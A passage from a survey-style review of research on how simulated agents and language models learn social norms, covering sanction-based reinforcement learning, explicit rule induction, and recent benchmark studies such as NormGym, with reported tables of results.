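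The classifier also had trouble with norms that everyone obeyed. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training it after 50 million time steps, because groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then got worse. They suggest that once a group has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves. The classifier may also have learned to recommend hitting cooperative neighbours, which agents occasionally did while exploring. Freezing the classifier keeps it from forgetting norms but also prevents it from learning new ones. It judges each situation from a single image, so it can only detect behaviour that leaves a visible trace, such as a change of colour.

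### Rules that an agent can cite

Sanctions can also teach agents rules that they can state. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that decide whether to let their owner's phone ring. The agents store rules such as "IF the call is urgent THEN ring", breed new rules from successful old ones, and estimate how much reward each rule brings. Some agents can explain a decision by citing the rules behind it. Nearby agents check these rules against their own and don't punish the decision if they are convinced.

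The table gives the results for a society whose members care equally about everyone's welfare. Cohesion is the share of an agent's actions that the affected agents regard as complying with norms.

| Agents | Cohesion | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed set of norms | 27% | 0.68 |
| Learn explicit norms | 56% | 1.21 |
| Learn explicit norms and explain their decisions | 89% | 1.94 |

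This answers part of the 2019 criticism, since the agents learned from sanctions and can still say which rules they followed. But cohesion measures how others see an agent's actions, so it can rise because they accept the agent's excuses. The agents that gave explanations developed a general norm of always letting the phone ring, even in a library.

An agent chooses between its rules by the reward it expects from them, so we can't tell from a rule such as "IF the call is urgent THEN ring" whether people require the agent to ring or its owner just likes to hear from friends.

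### Agents that listen for a "must"

The European project EMIL built agents that look for norms specifically. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, describe their design, called EMIL-A. Its central element is the normative belief, a belief that a behaviour is forbidden, obligatory or permitted for a certain set of agents in a certain situation. An agent forms such a belief in two steps:

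1. It receives a message that something is required or proper, such as "You must answer when asked" or "It is impolite not to answer when asked". It stores this as a candidate.
2. It then watches for compliance. If a large enough share of the others answer when asked, the candidate becomes a normative belief. If the agent sees no further instances within a certain time, it drops the candidate.

EMIL-A thus requires evidence of both demand and prevalence, the two conditions in the definition that Malle and colleagues published six years later. Such an agent could watch everyone on the beach eat ice cream without concluding that they must. But it depends on people saying "must" or "impolite", which they seldom do, and on their using those words to express a norm. If an ice-cream seller says "You must try the vanilla" on a day when nearly everyone orders vanilla, both conditions are met. As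 with the cricketers, the problem is that "must" can express good advice as well as an obligation.

Several EMIL simulations compared such norm recognisers with social conformers, which imitate others. *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence* (Andrighetto and Cecconi, 2010) found that when agents moved between social settings, norm recognisers could settle on a single behaviour but conformers could not. This is probably because conformers start copying a new crowd whenever they move, while norm recognisers keep their beliefs. In *Normal = Normative?* (Cecconi and Conte, 2009), a barrier stopped agents from moving between settings, and norm recognisers then formed new norms regardless of which actions were most common. *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2013) continued this work, comparing norm recognisers with "imitators following the rule of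 the majority".

The 2013 simulation by Cecconi and colleagues had almost the opposite outcome. Its agents moved around a grid and coloured the cells red, black or grey. They could imitate their neighbours or choose the colour that interfered least with the cells around them, and norm recognisers could also follow the norm they considered most salient. Red and black interfered strongly with each other, and grey interfered mildly with both:

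- Interference of red = 2 × black cells + 0.75 × grey cells
- Interference of black = 2 × red cells + 0.75 × grey cells
- Interference of grey = 0.75 × (red cells + black cells)

With four red, three black and two grey cells nearby, for example, the interference is 7.5 for red, 9.5 for black and 5.25 for grey, so grey is the best choice. But if all nine cells are red, the interference is 0 for red and 6.75 for grey, so a group of imitators that has drifted into red has no reason to leave it.

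Without norm recognisers, the world always ended up in one colour. With more norm recognisers, more grey cells remained at the end and two colours survived more often, one of them always grey. Each result was an average over 30 runs.

So norm recognisers made a group more uniform in one world and more varied in another. An outsider who saw only the final behaviour could not tell from its uniformity which kind of agent had produced it. The comparisons show that believing in norms can change what a group does. They are weaker evidence that the agents can tell norms from common behaviour, because the comparisons measured what the group settled on, not how often an agent's normative beliefs were correct.

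### The route that nobody takes

EMIL's agents need somebody to mention the norm. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method for a newcomer to a society where nobody mentions the norms and nobody breaks them, so there are no sanctions to learn from. The newcomer knows all the plans that people there could follow. It watches someone act, works out their goal, and generates the other plans that would have achieved it. Anything in those other plans that people never do may be forbidden, and anything they always do may be obligatory.

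Suppose travellers must not pass through London. A newcomer watches people travel from Aberdeen to Paris and notices that none of them changes planes in London, although a route through London exists. It records a possible prohibition on being in London while travelling. In the basic version, the newcomer deletes the prohibition if it sees one traveller break it. In a second version, it counts the evidence for and against the prohibition and keeps the prohibition if the ratio is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10, it would keep the prohibition if 19 travellers avoided London and one passed through, a ratio of 19 to 1.

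A method like this can discover a prohibition that everyone obeys, which ordinary observation tends to miss. But the algorithm doesn't account for how good the neglected route would have been. If everyone avoids London when it is on the quickest route, that suggests a prohibition, but if the route through London takes nine hours longer, people would avoid it without one. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that such differences between routes lead to false positives, and that some apparent obligations may be informal conventions, or things people do because they have no alternative or because they benefit. They planned to filter these out in later work.

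The method can also mistake an inaccessible place for a forbidden one. If a rule bans traffic on the only two roads to a village, the newcomer will never see anyone there and will list the village itself as forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi regard this as harmless, since nobody who obeys the rules can get to the village anyway, but the error would matter if one of the roads reopened.

They report an unpublished test on a simulated road network, in which a simpler version identified the norms when all drivers complied. After observing only a few journeys, it also produced many obligations that did not exist. They left a detailed evaluation to future work.

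### Norms as rules in a game

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested how accurately an agent can learn explicit norms by watching others in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their framework extends the Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act in a shared world. At each time step, every agent chooses an action. The actions together determine the next state, possibly with some chance involved, and each agent receives a reward that represents its own desires.

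A *norm-augmented* Markov game adds norms. A norm ν is a function that looks at what an agent has done so far and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. Each agent starts with beliefs about which norms everyone follows nearly all the time, and updates them as it watches. It also has a cost C(ν) for violating each norm, which represents how much it wants to comply. If an agent is certain which set of norms N is in force, its total reward at each step is

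R′ = R − Σ C(ν) ν(h),

where R is its ordinary reward, h is its history, and the sum runs over the norms in N. An uncertain agent weights the costs by its beliefs.

The norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition consists of a type of action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent may not move to a cell if the cell contains apples and belongs to somebody else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a result to bring about, and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. While no obligation is active, an agent collects apples in ways the prohibitions allow. When an obligation becomes active, the agent makes a plan to fulfil it.

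To learn the norms, an agent asks how likely the others' actions would be if a certain norm were in force. By Bayes' rule,

P(ν | a) ∝ π(a | ν) P(ν),

where P(ν) is its previous belief in the norm and π(a | ν) is the probability of the observed action a under that norm. The agent assumes that others usually choose what is best for them given the norm, with π(a | ν) proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the long-term value of the action.

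In a simplified example with the values from the experiments, taking an apple adds 1 to the value of an action and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. An agent stands next to an apple on somebody else's land and can take it or walk on. If there is no property norm, taking it has a value of 1 and walking on has a value of 0, so the agent walks on with probability 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. If there is a norm, both actions have a value of 0, so the probability is 0.5. Each observation of an agent walking on therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 0.5 / 0.27, or about 1.86. The learner starts with a belief of 5% in each norm and adopts a norm when that belief reaches 95%, which takes ten such observations in this example. If there is no apple, the learner learns nothing from seeing someone walk past, because there was nothing to take.

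### Most of the norms it learned were false

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", for 300 time steps. It considered 68 possible norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations). Some were sensible, such as paying somebody at regular intervals, and others were not, such as never moving while facing north. The experienced agents followed up to five of the 68.

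Recall is the share of active norms that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were active. Each figure is an average over 13 runs.

| Active norms | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

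With five active norms, the learner found most of them within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from sanctions without a model of their world may need millions. But it also adopted many norms that nobody followed, and its precision fell as it kept watching. Judging from the averages, it ended up with about 13 norms, of which roughly four were real. With one active norm, it ended up with about nine or ten, and they included the real one only a little more than half the time.

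Although a precision of 0.06 is low, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did about four times better than chance, both with one active norm and with five. Picking norms at random would give a precision of 1 in 68 with one active norm and 5 in 68 with five. The learner inferred roughly nine norms that didn't exist in each case, and these lower precision more when there is only one real norm to find.

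Some of the errors were also harmless. Anyone who must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted must also clean it when it is more than 40% polluted, but the second rule counted as a false norm. The learner adopted such redundant norms because it judged each norm as though it were the only one in force. It made this approximation because 68 possible norms can form 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 300 billion billion.

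Other errors are the kind of confusion that Malle and colleagues had in mind. The learner often inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The others cleaned the river regularly, so it did not get that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this an "accidentally fulfilled prohibition". Perhaps a learner that judged the norms together would have inferred that the cleaners' duty already explained the state of the river.

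The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to run after the cleaner to do so and often failed. A human newcomer would probably notice these attempts, but after 300 steps the learner's average belief in the obligation was only 0.4, because it tended to infer that there was no norm when the norm was merely hard to fulfil.

### Why explicit rules were not enough

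This learner represents much of what a record of a norm would need: the type, the action, the context and the role. It can state its norms and plan with them. But a "prohibited" entry is only as reliable as the inference behind it, and the learner could explain behaviour only by the rewards it knew about and the norms on its list. It could not consider that the farmer was trying but couldn't catch up, or that the situation never came up because the river was clean.

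The framework also leaves out agents' demands that others comply, and no agent in these experiments criticises or punishes another. The learner's initial beliefs concern which rules everyone follows nearly all the time, and the cost of a violation represents an agent's own wish to comply. A habit that everyone kept up against their own interests would therefore look like a norm to the learner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that adding sanctions to the framework would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it.

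They don't think agents should represent every norm as a rule, either. Practices and rituals may be better represented as habits or skills, which an agent can learn by trial and error. They favour rules for other norms because people can combine rules, apply them to new cases and argue about them.

Assuming that everyone follows the same norms makes learning much faster, because the learner can pool its observations of different agents and doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. In another experiment, agents died and newcomers who didn't know the norms replaced them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from all five of the others. Obligations applied to particular roles, and each role had only two agents, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn from. The group gradually forgot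 these obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps. This was partly because agents reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and often gave up on an obligation halfway through.

But the assumption can also produce norms where none existed. In a further experiment, three agents started without any norms, and each assumed the other two knew the rules. They read norms into each other's behaviour and tried following them, which gave each other more evidence that the norms existed. They ended up with a shared set, much of it silly. One of the most frequent was a ban on moving while facing east. The agents' mistaken belief had become true, at least in the sense that they all followed the rule and believed in it. By the definition of Malle and colleagues, it would still not be a norm, because no agent demanded that the others follow it.

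The assumption could mislead a learner more seriously in a community with several groups. If locals queue at an ice-cream stand and tourists don't, a learner that expects one rule for everybody may conclude that there is no norm, or that the tourists are bad at following it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can represent different rules for cleaners and farmers, but only because the designers put these roles on its list.

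### The uses and limits of small worlds

Researchers can count an agent's mistakes in small worlds like these. Nobody could calculate the precision of a newcomer's beliefs about the norms of a real town, because nobody has a complete list of those norms. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, as when Köster and colleagues added a single taboo, whereas an anthropologist cannot add a food taboo to half of a sample of villages. In its summary of the published study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind hopes that such models will lead to richer and more detailed simulations of the world.

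But the designers also supply much of what a real newcomer would have to find out. The berry world marks everyone who breaks a taboo, EMIL's agents receive messages containing "must", and Oren and Meneguzzi's newcomer already knows every possible plan. The 68 norms included all five correct answers, but on a real beach the correct rule might not be on the learner's list, and the learner would then have to explain people's behaviour by whichever wrong rule fitted best. For the same reason, the berry experiment shows that practice at punishing *can* make silly rules useful, but it does not show that human societies have silly rules because of it.

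These systems all date from 2009 to 2024. Researchers have since continued to work both on agents that represent norms and on models in which norms emerge from behaviour. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) explains how norms can emerge through correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate by a shared signal and no player gains by being the only one to ignore it. Drivers at a traffic light are the usual example. Alcaraz lists several research questions about explicit norms, including how to detect a prohibition that nobody enforces. Another, which Alcaraz considers partly unsolved, is how to tell an individual's norms from those of a society.

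*NormGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can learn norms through social interaction, cites Bayesian rule induction as one way to model shared norms. It also notes that some existing tests use recognisable social conventions. An agent that has read about property could leave an apple on someone else's land alone without having learned anything from the group. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner avoided this problem because it started with no knowledge of property.

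## Language models as newcomers in groups with hidden rules

The training text of large language models covers far more norms than those about property. Researchers testing whether a model can learn a norm from a group therefore have to choose one that can't have appeared in that text.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to notice social sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them, and act differently afterwards. They don't think a list of norms can replace this ability, because norms change and every list has gaps. One of their examples is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local politician urges the agent to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. The agent's instructions don't cover this,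 so it has to predict what the community would accept or punish.

They define competence formally by comparing a newcomer with an insider. Let θ be what the newcomer doesn't know about a community: which actions its members regard as punishable, how they respond to those actions, and how they otherwise behave. The newcomer might enter any of many communities, some more likely than others. It is ε-competent if, across all of them, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew θ from the start.

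Even a perfect learner can't always get ε down to zero. Suppose half of all communities punish people who start a queue to the left of the counter, the other half punish people who start it to the right, and the newcomer is first in line, so it has nobody to observe. It has to guess and will be wrong half the time. If the punishment is a loss of 2 points, the newcomer loses 1 point on average, so ε cannot be lower than 1.

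An agent could be highly competent in this sense and still push in whenever nobody is looking. It would lack what Hadfield and her co-authors call normative compliance, keeping to the community's rules even when a breach would go unpunished. They measure compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those an established member would take, with later actions counting for less.

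Hadfield also co-wrote two 2026 studies that tested language models on silly rules. Because such rules serve no purpose, a model can't guess them from what would be sensible.

### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a group that debates difficult multiple-choice questions. The two established members are copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. In an ordinary debate, every agent answers the question, reads the others' answers and reasons, then revises its own. In this experiment, the established members first check whether the newcomer's latest message follows their hidden rule. If it does, they share their reasoning. If it doesn't, they reply "No response."

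Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules. Some concern the form of a message, requiring, for example, a check mark or exactly two uses of the word "true". Others require invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of a message or "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer benefits from learning the rule because its answers improve when the other members share their reasoning. Over 50 questions, it at first only watches the members talk to each other, then joins in more and more often.

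The simplest newcomer had only a memory, which was a record in its prompt of the last ten debates, including the replies it had received. It seldom followed the rule, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a separate component to work out norms.

A simpler explanation for part of this failure is that the memory-only newcomer was never told that the group had a rule. Its instructions were to take part in reasoned debate and, if the others avoided discussion, to find constructive ways to get them talking again. A newcomer with those instructions might respond to silence by becoming friendlier, and would have little reason to count check marks.

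An experiment without sanctions shows how much it can matter whether a model is looking for a rule. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, gave eight models 38 invented group chats whose members followed an unstated pattern. In one chat, members answered yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", and in another they responded to bad news with a practical question instead of sympathy. Each chat contained two or three demonstrations of the pattern. The model then wrote the next message, and a language model acting as judge decided whether it fitted the pattern. In one condition, the instructions hinted that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

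| Model | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

Two models could evidently find most of the patterns once the hint gave them a reason to look. The hint did little for most of the others, so a failure to look can't be the whole explanation. The judge was also a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Winiarek and colleagues found broadly the same results when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge.

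Nobody in these chats objects to anything, so the chats show how common a behaviour is but not whether the group demands it. Friends who answer only "yes" may be enforcing brevity, or they may be busy. The debates at least contain a sanction, though an uninformative one.

### Four ways to work out the rule

Wynn and colleagues then added a second model, which rewrites the newcomer's draft before the group reads it. They tried four designs:

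| Design | What the second model receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Past conversations | Rewrites the draft to match their patterns, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Past conversations in which members follow the rule | Sums up the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | The same, plus newcomer messages that the group refused to answer | Looks for the smallest rule that explains the difference, then applies it |
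| Theory of Mind | Messages from the members and the newcomer | Estimates what each member thinks the rule is and how strongly they enforce it, then settles on a rule and applies it |

All four methods helped, but the results varied widely. Direct Edit was the most reliable, following the rule about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the rewriting models, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the second model sums up the rule wrongly, every later message will be wrong too.

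The design that never states a rule thus did better overall than those that do. But matching patterns works well only if the norm is the main pattern to match, as it was in these first experiments, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems that norms can be learned without being stated.

The scores also depended on details unrelated to a rule's complexity. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same kind of rule for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how a model splits up words, or which examples it happened to see, may matter as much as the rule.

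### Copying the habits along with the rule

Members of real groups also have personal habits, so Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks from the same list of behaviours. The group didn't enforce these quirks. In one group, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". A newcomer who left out all three quirks would still have got its answers.

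The newcomers copied the quirks anyway. Combinations of design and model that followed the rule better also copied the quirks more, and many combinations copied the quirks more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which compare the members' messages with the newcomer's, copied them somewhat less.

In the lightning-bolt group, the Theory of Mind design produced a rule that every message had to contain all four items. It also assigned them functions: lightning bolts for paragraphs, stars for secondary points in lists, and "side" and "velmish" as tags for sentences or paragraphs. Only one of the four items was required, and the other three were habits. In another group, the rule was to include a star, and "velmish" was one of the habits. The Contrastive design produced a rule that every message must include "velmish", and missed the star. Malle and colleagues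 described this confusion in 2019, but here it occurs in systems that can put what they have learned into words.

Some of the copying is less serious than it looks. The instructions for Direct Edit were to match the patterns in the conversations, and quirks are patterns. A message counted as copying if it contained any of the three quirks, so a newcomer had three ways to copy and only one way to follow the rule. "Side" is also an ordinary word that can appear by accident. Copying everything is sensible when it has no penalty, since the newcomer gets its answers whichever of the four items is the rule.

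To make copying a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet before answering. Both the newcomer and the rewriting model were told about the limit. Preschoolers copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but here accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every design and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B.

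Wynn and colleagues infer that the newcomers kept copying and ran out of words. The fall was indeed especially steep for the combinations that had copied most before, but this evidence is indirect. A lightning bolt is also harder to notice in a message that begins with a sonnet, so a newcomer could lose track of the rule without writing any sonnets itself.

### A café with a hidden norm

The second study, by Binze Li, Zihuan Zhang and colleagues, replaces conversation with movement. In *NormGym*, a newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café or a library, with six to ten agents in it. The newcomer has two goals worth 10 points each, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. The world also has one of 50 hidden norms, which the newcomer can physically break. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on it for one step, visible to everyone, and the agent loses 20 points,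 as much as both goals are worth together.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. After each step, it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are sanctions to observe. Li and colleagues then test the newcomer three times in the same café and three times in a different place, such as a bank, without letting it revise its final statement of the norm. In each test, an agent taking the shortest route would break the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violations.

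The table gives joint success in the familiar café for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol when Li and colleagues told it the norm.

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Procedure | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
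| Coordination | The queue goes one step right, then straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | Agents in orange leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All 50 norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

The last column shows that GPT-5.6 Sol failed mostly because it had not worked out the norm. It could stand correctly in a crooked queue when it was given a description of the queue. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% on the goals alone, so getting around the café was not its main problem either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a joint success rate of 24.0%, and none of the four smaller open-weight models exceeded 3.3%.

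People scored 88.0%, counting only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues used the best attempt because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. The score doesn't show whether a typical person would outperform Claude Opus 5, or by how much.

Joint success also gives an incomplete picture of what a model has learned. Claude Opus 5 often ended up stating the norm as four or more rules, and 43% of its rules were spurious, meaning they added a requirement that did not exist. In one café it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a prescribed route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. An agent can follow such rules and still pass every test, as long as the rules don't keep it from its goals. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rule learner had the same weakness,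 finding most of the real norms but also many imaginary ones.

### Learning from one's own punishments

The models' statements of the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and so kept getting new evidence. The statements improved most after a model broke a norm itself, less after it saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

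Some of this is reasonable, because an unpenalised walk across the café rules out only the norms that would have forbidden it. But in one case GPT-5.6 Sol ignored evidence that did contradict the norm it had inferred. At step 40, it thought that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Between then and step 96, other agents made 173 such moves, about three per step, and none received a red cross. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the idea only when it received a penalty itself.

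The design of the test may have added to the problem. At each step, the model received text listing its own penalties, including up to five from more than ten steps ago. Other agents' penalties appeared only as red crosses in the picture of the current moment. A step later, the model had no record of those crosses unless it had mentioned them in its reasoning. Human participants, who mostly reported learning from others or from both kinds of evidence, could rely on their own memories.

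In an earlier test, some models did seem to learn from other people's example. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats with hidden norms, where the other members objected to breaches. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later broke a norm less often if they had seen more demonstrations of it before their first breach. The rank correlations were −0.33 and −0.24, and four open-weight models showed no such relationship. The two correlations may not reflect learning, because a model that tends to keep a certain norm anyway will first break it late, after many demonstrations, and will rarely break it again.

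### Penalties and extra training

Li and colleagues also used deep reinforcement learning to train agents that had no language. A separate neural network for each norm learned from scratch, over a million steps, how much reward to expect from each action. Without penalties for violations or collisions, the two kinds of network they tried reached 100.0% and 98.3% of their goals in the familiar café, but broke the norm in most tests. With the penalties, they reached only 10.7% and 16.0% of their goals, and their joint success was 8.0% and 12.7%.

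The networks trained with penalties spent 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing else. They had apparently learned that moving was dangerous. Standing still avoided punishment, but it didn't get the coffee ordered. This is an extreme form of the problem with the forbidden berry, because the penalty lowered the value of acting in general instead of teaching the networks what the group objected to.

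In unfamiliar places, the joint success of both kinds of network fell to 2.0%, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 55.3% to 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 44.0% to 40.7%. A statement such as "leave by the left door" still makes sense in a bank, but a table of good moves in the café does not. This fits Malle and colleagues' argument for explicit norms, although language models also have far more general knowledge than a network that has only seen one café.

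Li and colleagues tested whether training on norms could teach the general skill. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared four exercises: picking the right norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a combination of the last two. The model improved at every exercise. For example, its accuracy in judging other agents rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

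Little of this carried over to the café. The model's joint success rose from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 tests) after the combined training, but stayed at zero after training on judgement alone. None of the exercises made the model noticeably more likely to revise its judgements after watching others. Larger models might gain more, since this one reached less than a quarter of its goals before training and would have struggled in the café even if there had been no norm.

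### Why the two distractor tests disagree

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model would mistake a common behaviour for the norm. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody punished. In some tests these agents all left by the same door, and in the rest they paused after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test for six of the eight norms and never named the extra behaviour as the norm. In the debates, by contrast, the newcomers copied unenforced quirks all the time.

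The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the other two norms, each of which forbade one of the doors. On one of them, it took the others' pauses as a sign that they were queueing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule about the door. So it did infer a norm from the pausing, though not that everyone must pause after each move.

Another difference is that Wynn and colleagues counted copied behaviour, while Li and colleagues looked at success and at the stated norm. A newcomer that paused after every move like the others could still have reached its goals without a violation. But copying the others' choice of door could have made it miss a goal, because in the tests with that distractor the newcomer was told which door to use.

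The clarity of the sanctions probably matters a great deal. In the café, a red cross marks the offender at the step where the offence occurs. In the debate, "No response." applies to a whole message rather than to a particular word, symbol or paragraph. The newcomer could test whether the star is required by leaving it out and seeing whether the others still answer, but a newcomer that copies everything never does this. The group chats of Jacniacki and Bilski also suggest that clarity matters, since models backed down after 80.4% of direct callouts but only 61.4% of sanctions that took the form of mocking imitation.

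The debates were easier in another respect, which makes the copying in them harder to excuse. Each quirk belonged to an individual member, and the members answered each other regardless. A newcomer could therefore have ruled out the star as a norm by noticing that one member never used it. In the café, every other agent showed the additional behaviour, so a newcomer could tell only from the sanctions that it wasn't the norm.

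The choice of norms in the distractor test favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. Its joint success across all 50 norms was 44.0%, but the test used only norms it had already mastered. Learning a norm with the distractor present would be a harder test, and the distractor might have hurt its performance more on norms it had found difficult.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also a far stronger model than those in the debates with quirks. Strength may help, but the debates give little reason to expect it to prevent copying, since the combinations that followed the rule best also copied most. Claude Opus 5, the best newcomer in the café, stated more spurious rules than correct ones.

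The difficulty of carrying out a rule explains less of the newcomers' behaviour. In the debates, models followed rules that required an exact count only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for rules that required a minimum. Even Gemma 4 31B followed exact-count rules only 28% of the time. Some of these newcomers may have known the rule and miscounted. Miscounting would explain low scores on the rule, but not why newcomers added the stars and the "velmish".

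The results are therefore compatible. A strong model that is told to look for a norm, and is shown exactly who gets punished and when, can often keep track of the norm despite a distraction. Smaller models with vaguer feedback confuse norms with habits. Researchers could test whether the models or the sanctions explain the difference by putting GPT-5.6 Sol into the debates with quirks, or by making the red crosses in the café less precise.

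Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two studies, so the scores may be out of date. In the café, the gap between the small models and Claude Opus 5 suggests that general ability helps a great deal. But higher joint success alone wouldn't show that a newer model can tell norms from habits, because an agent that follows one real rule and three imaginary ones can still get a perfect score.

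## Whether language models tell what people do from what people demand

A language model's training text already describes how people behave and what they expect of each other, so the model doesn't have to learn familiar norms from a group. Researchers can question it directly and compare its answers with people's. But even if a model answers well, its actions may not reflect the difference between what is common and what is required.

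### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The strongest result in the models' favour comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, whistling and reading, with 15 situations, such as on a bus or in church, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5, a leading OpenAI model of early 2025, estimated the average rating for each scenario.

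Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings. They were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings came that close. Three other models did nearly as well:

| Model | Average error | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

However, the participants gave their own opinion, while the models predicted the average. Someone who doesn't mind people crying on buses may answer 8 while knowing that most others would answer lower. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that a rating of appropriateness mainly reflects how a person perceives a shared norm. They also suggest a fairer test, in which people predict the average too. Without that test, we know that the models predict American opinion very well, but not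 whether they predict it better than Americans do.

The models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Three of the four rated reading in church too low, and GPT-4.5 gave it 2.73 when people gave it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models' ratings reflected someone reading alone during the service, whereas people thought of reading hymns and prayers. Part of the correlation is an artefact, because chance variation in the average human rating shifts every model's error in the same direction. That average had a typical standard error of 0.32, which by a rough calculation would produce a correlation of about 0.1, so most of the overlap must come from the models or the text they learned from.

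More fundamentally, the scale doesn't separate what people do from what they demand. On a beach, eating ice cream and joining the end of the line would probably both score close to 9, although only queueing is required. The participants may also have rated some behaviours lower because they were odd. They gave running in one's own room only 5.15 and drinking water at a job interview 5.39, though hardly anyone would forbid either. All four models rated both higher, perhaps because they treated "appropriate" as "permitted". That doesn't explain why GPT-4.5 gave waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02 when people gave it 7.72.

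### What bystanders would do and what they should do

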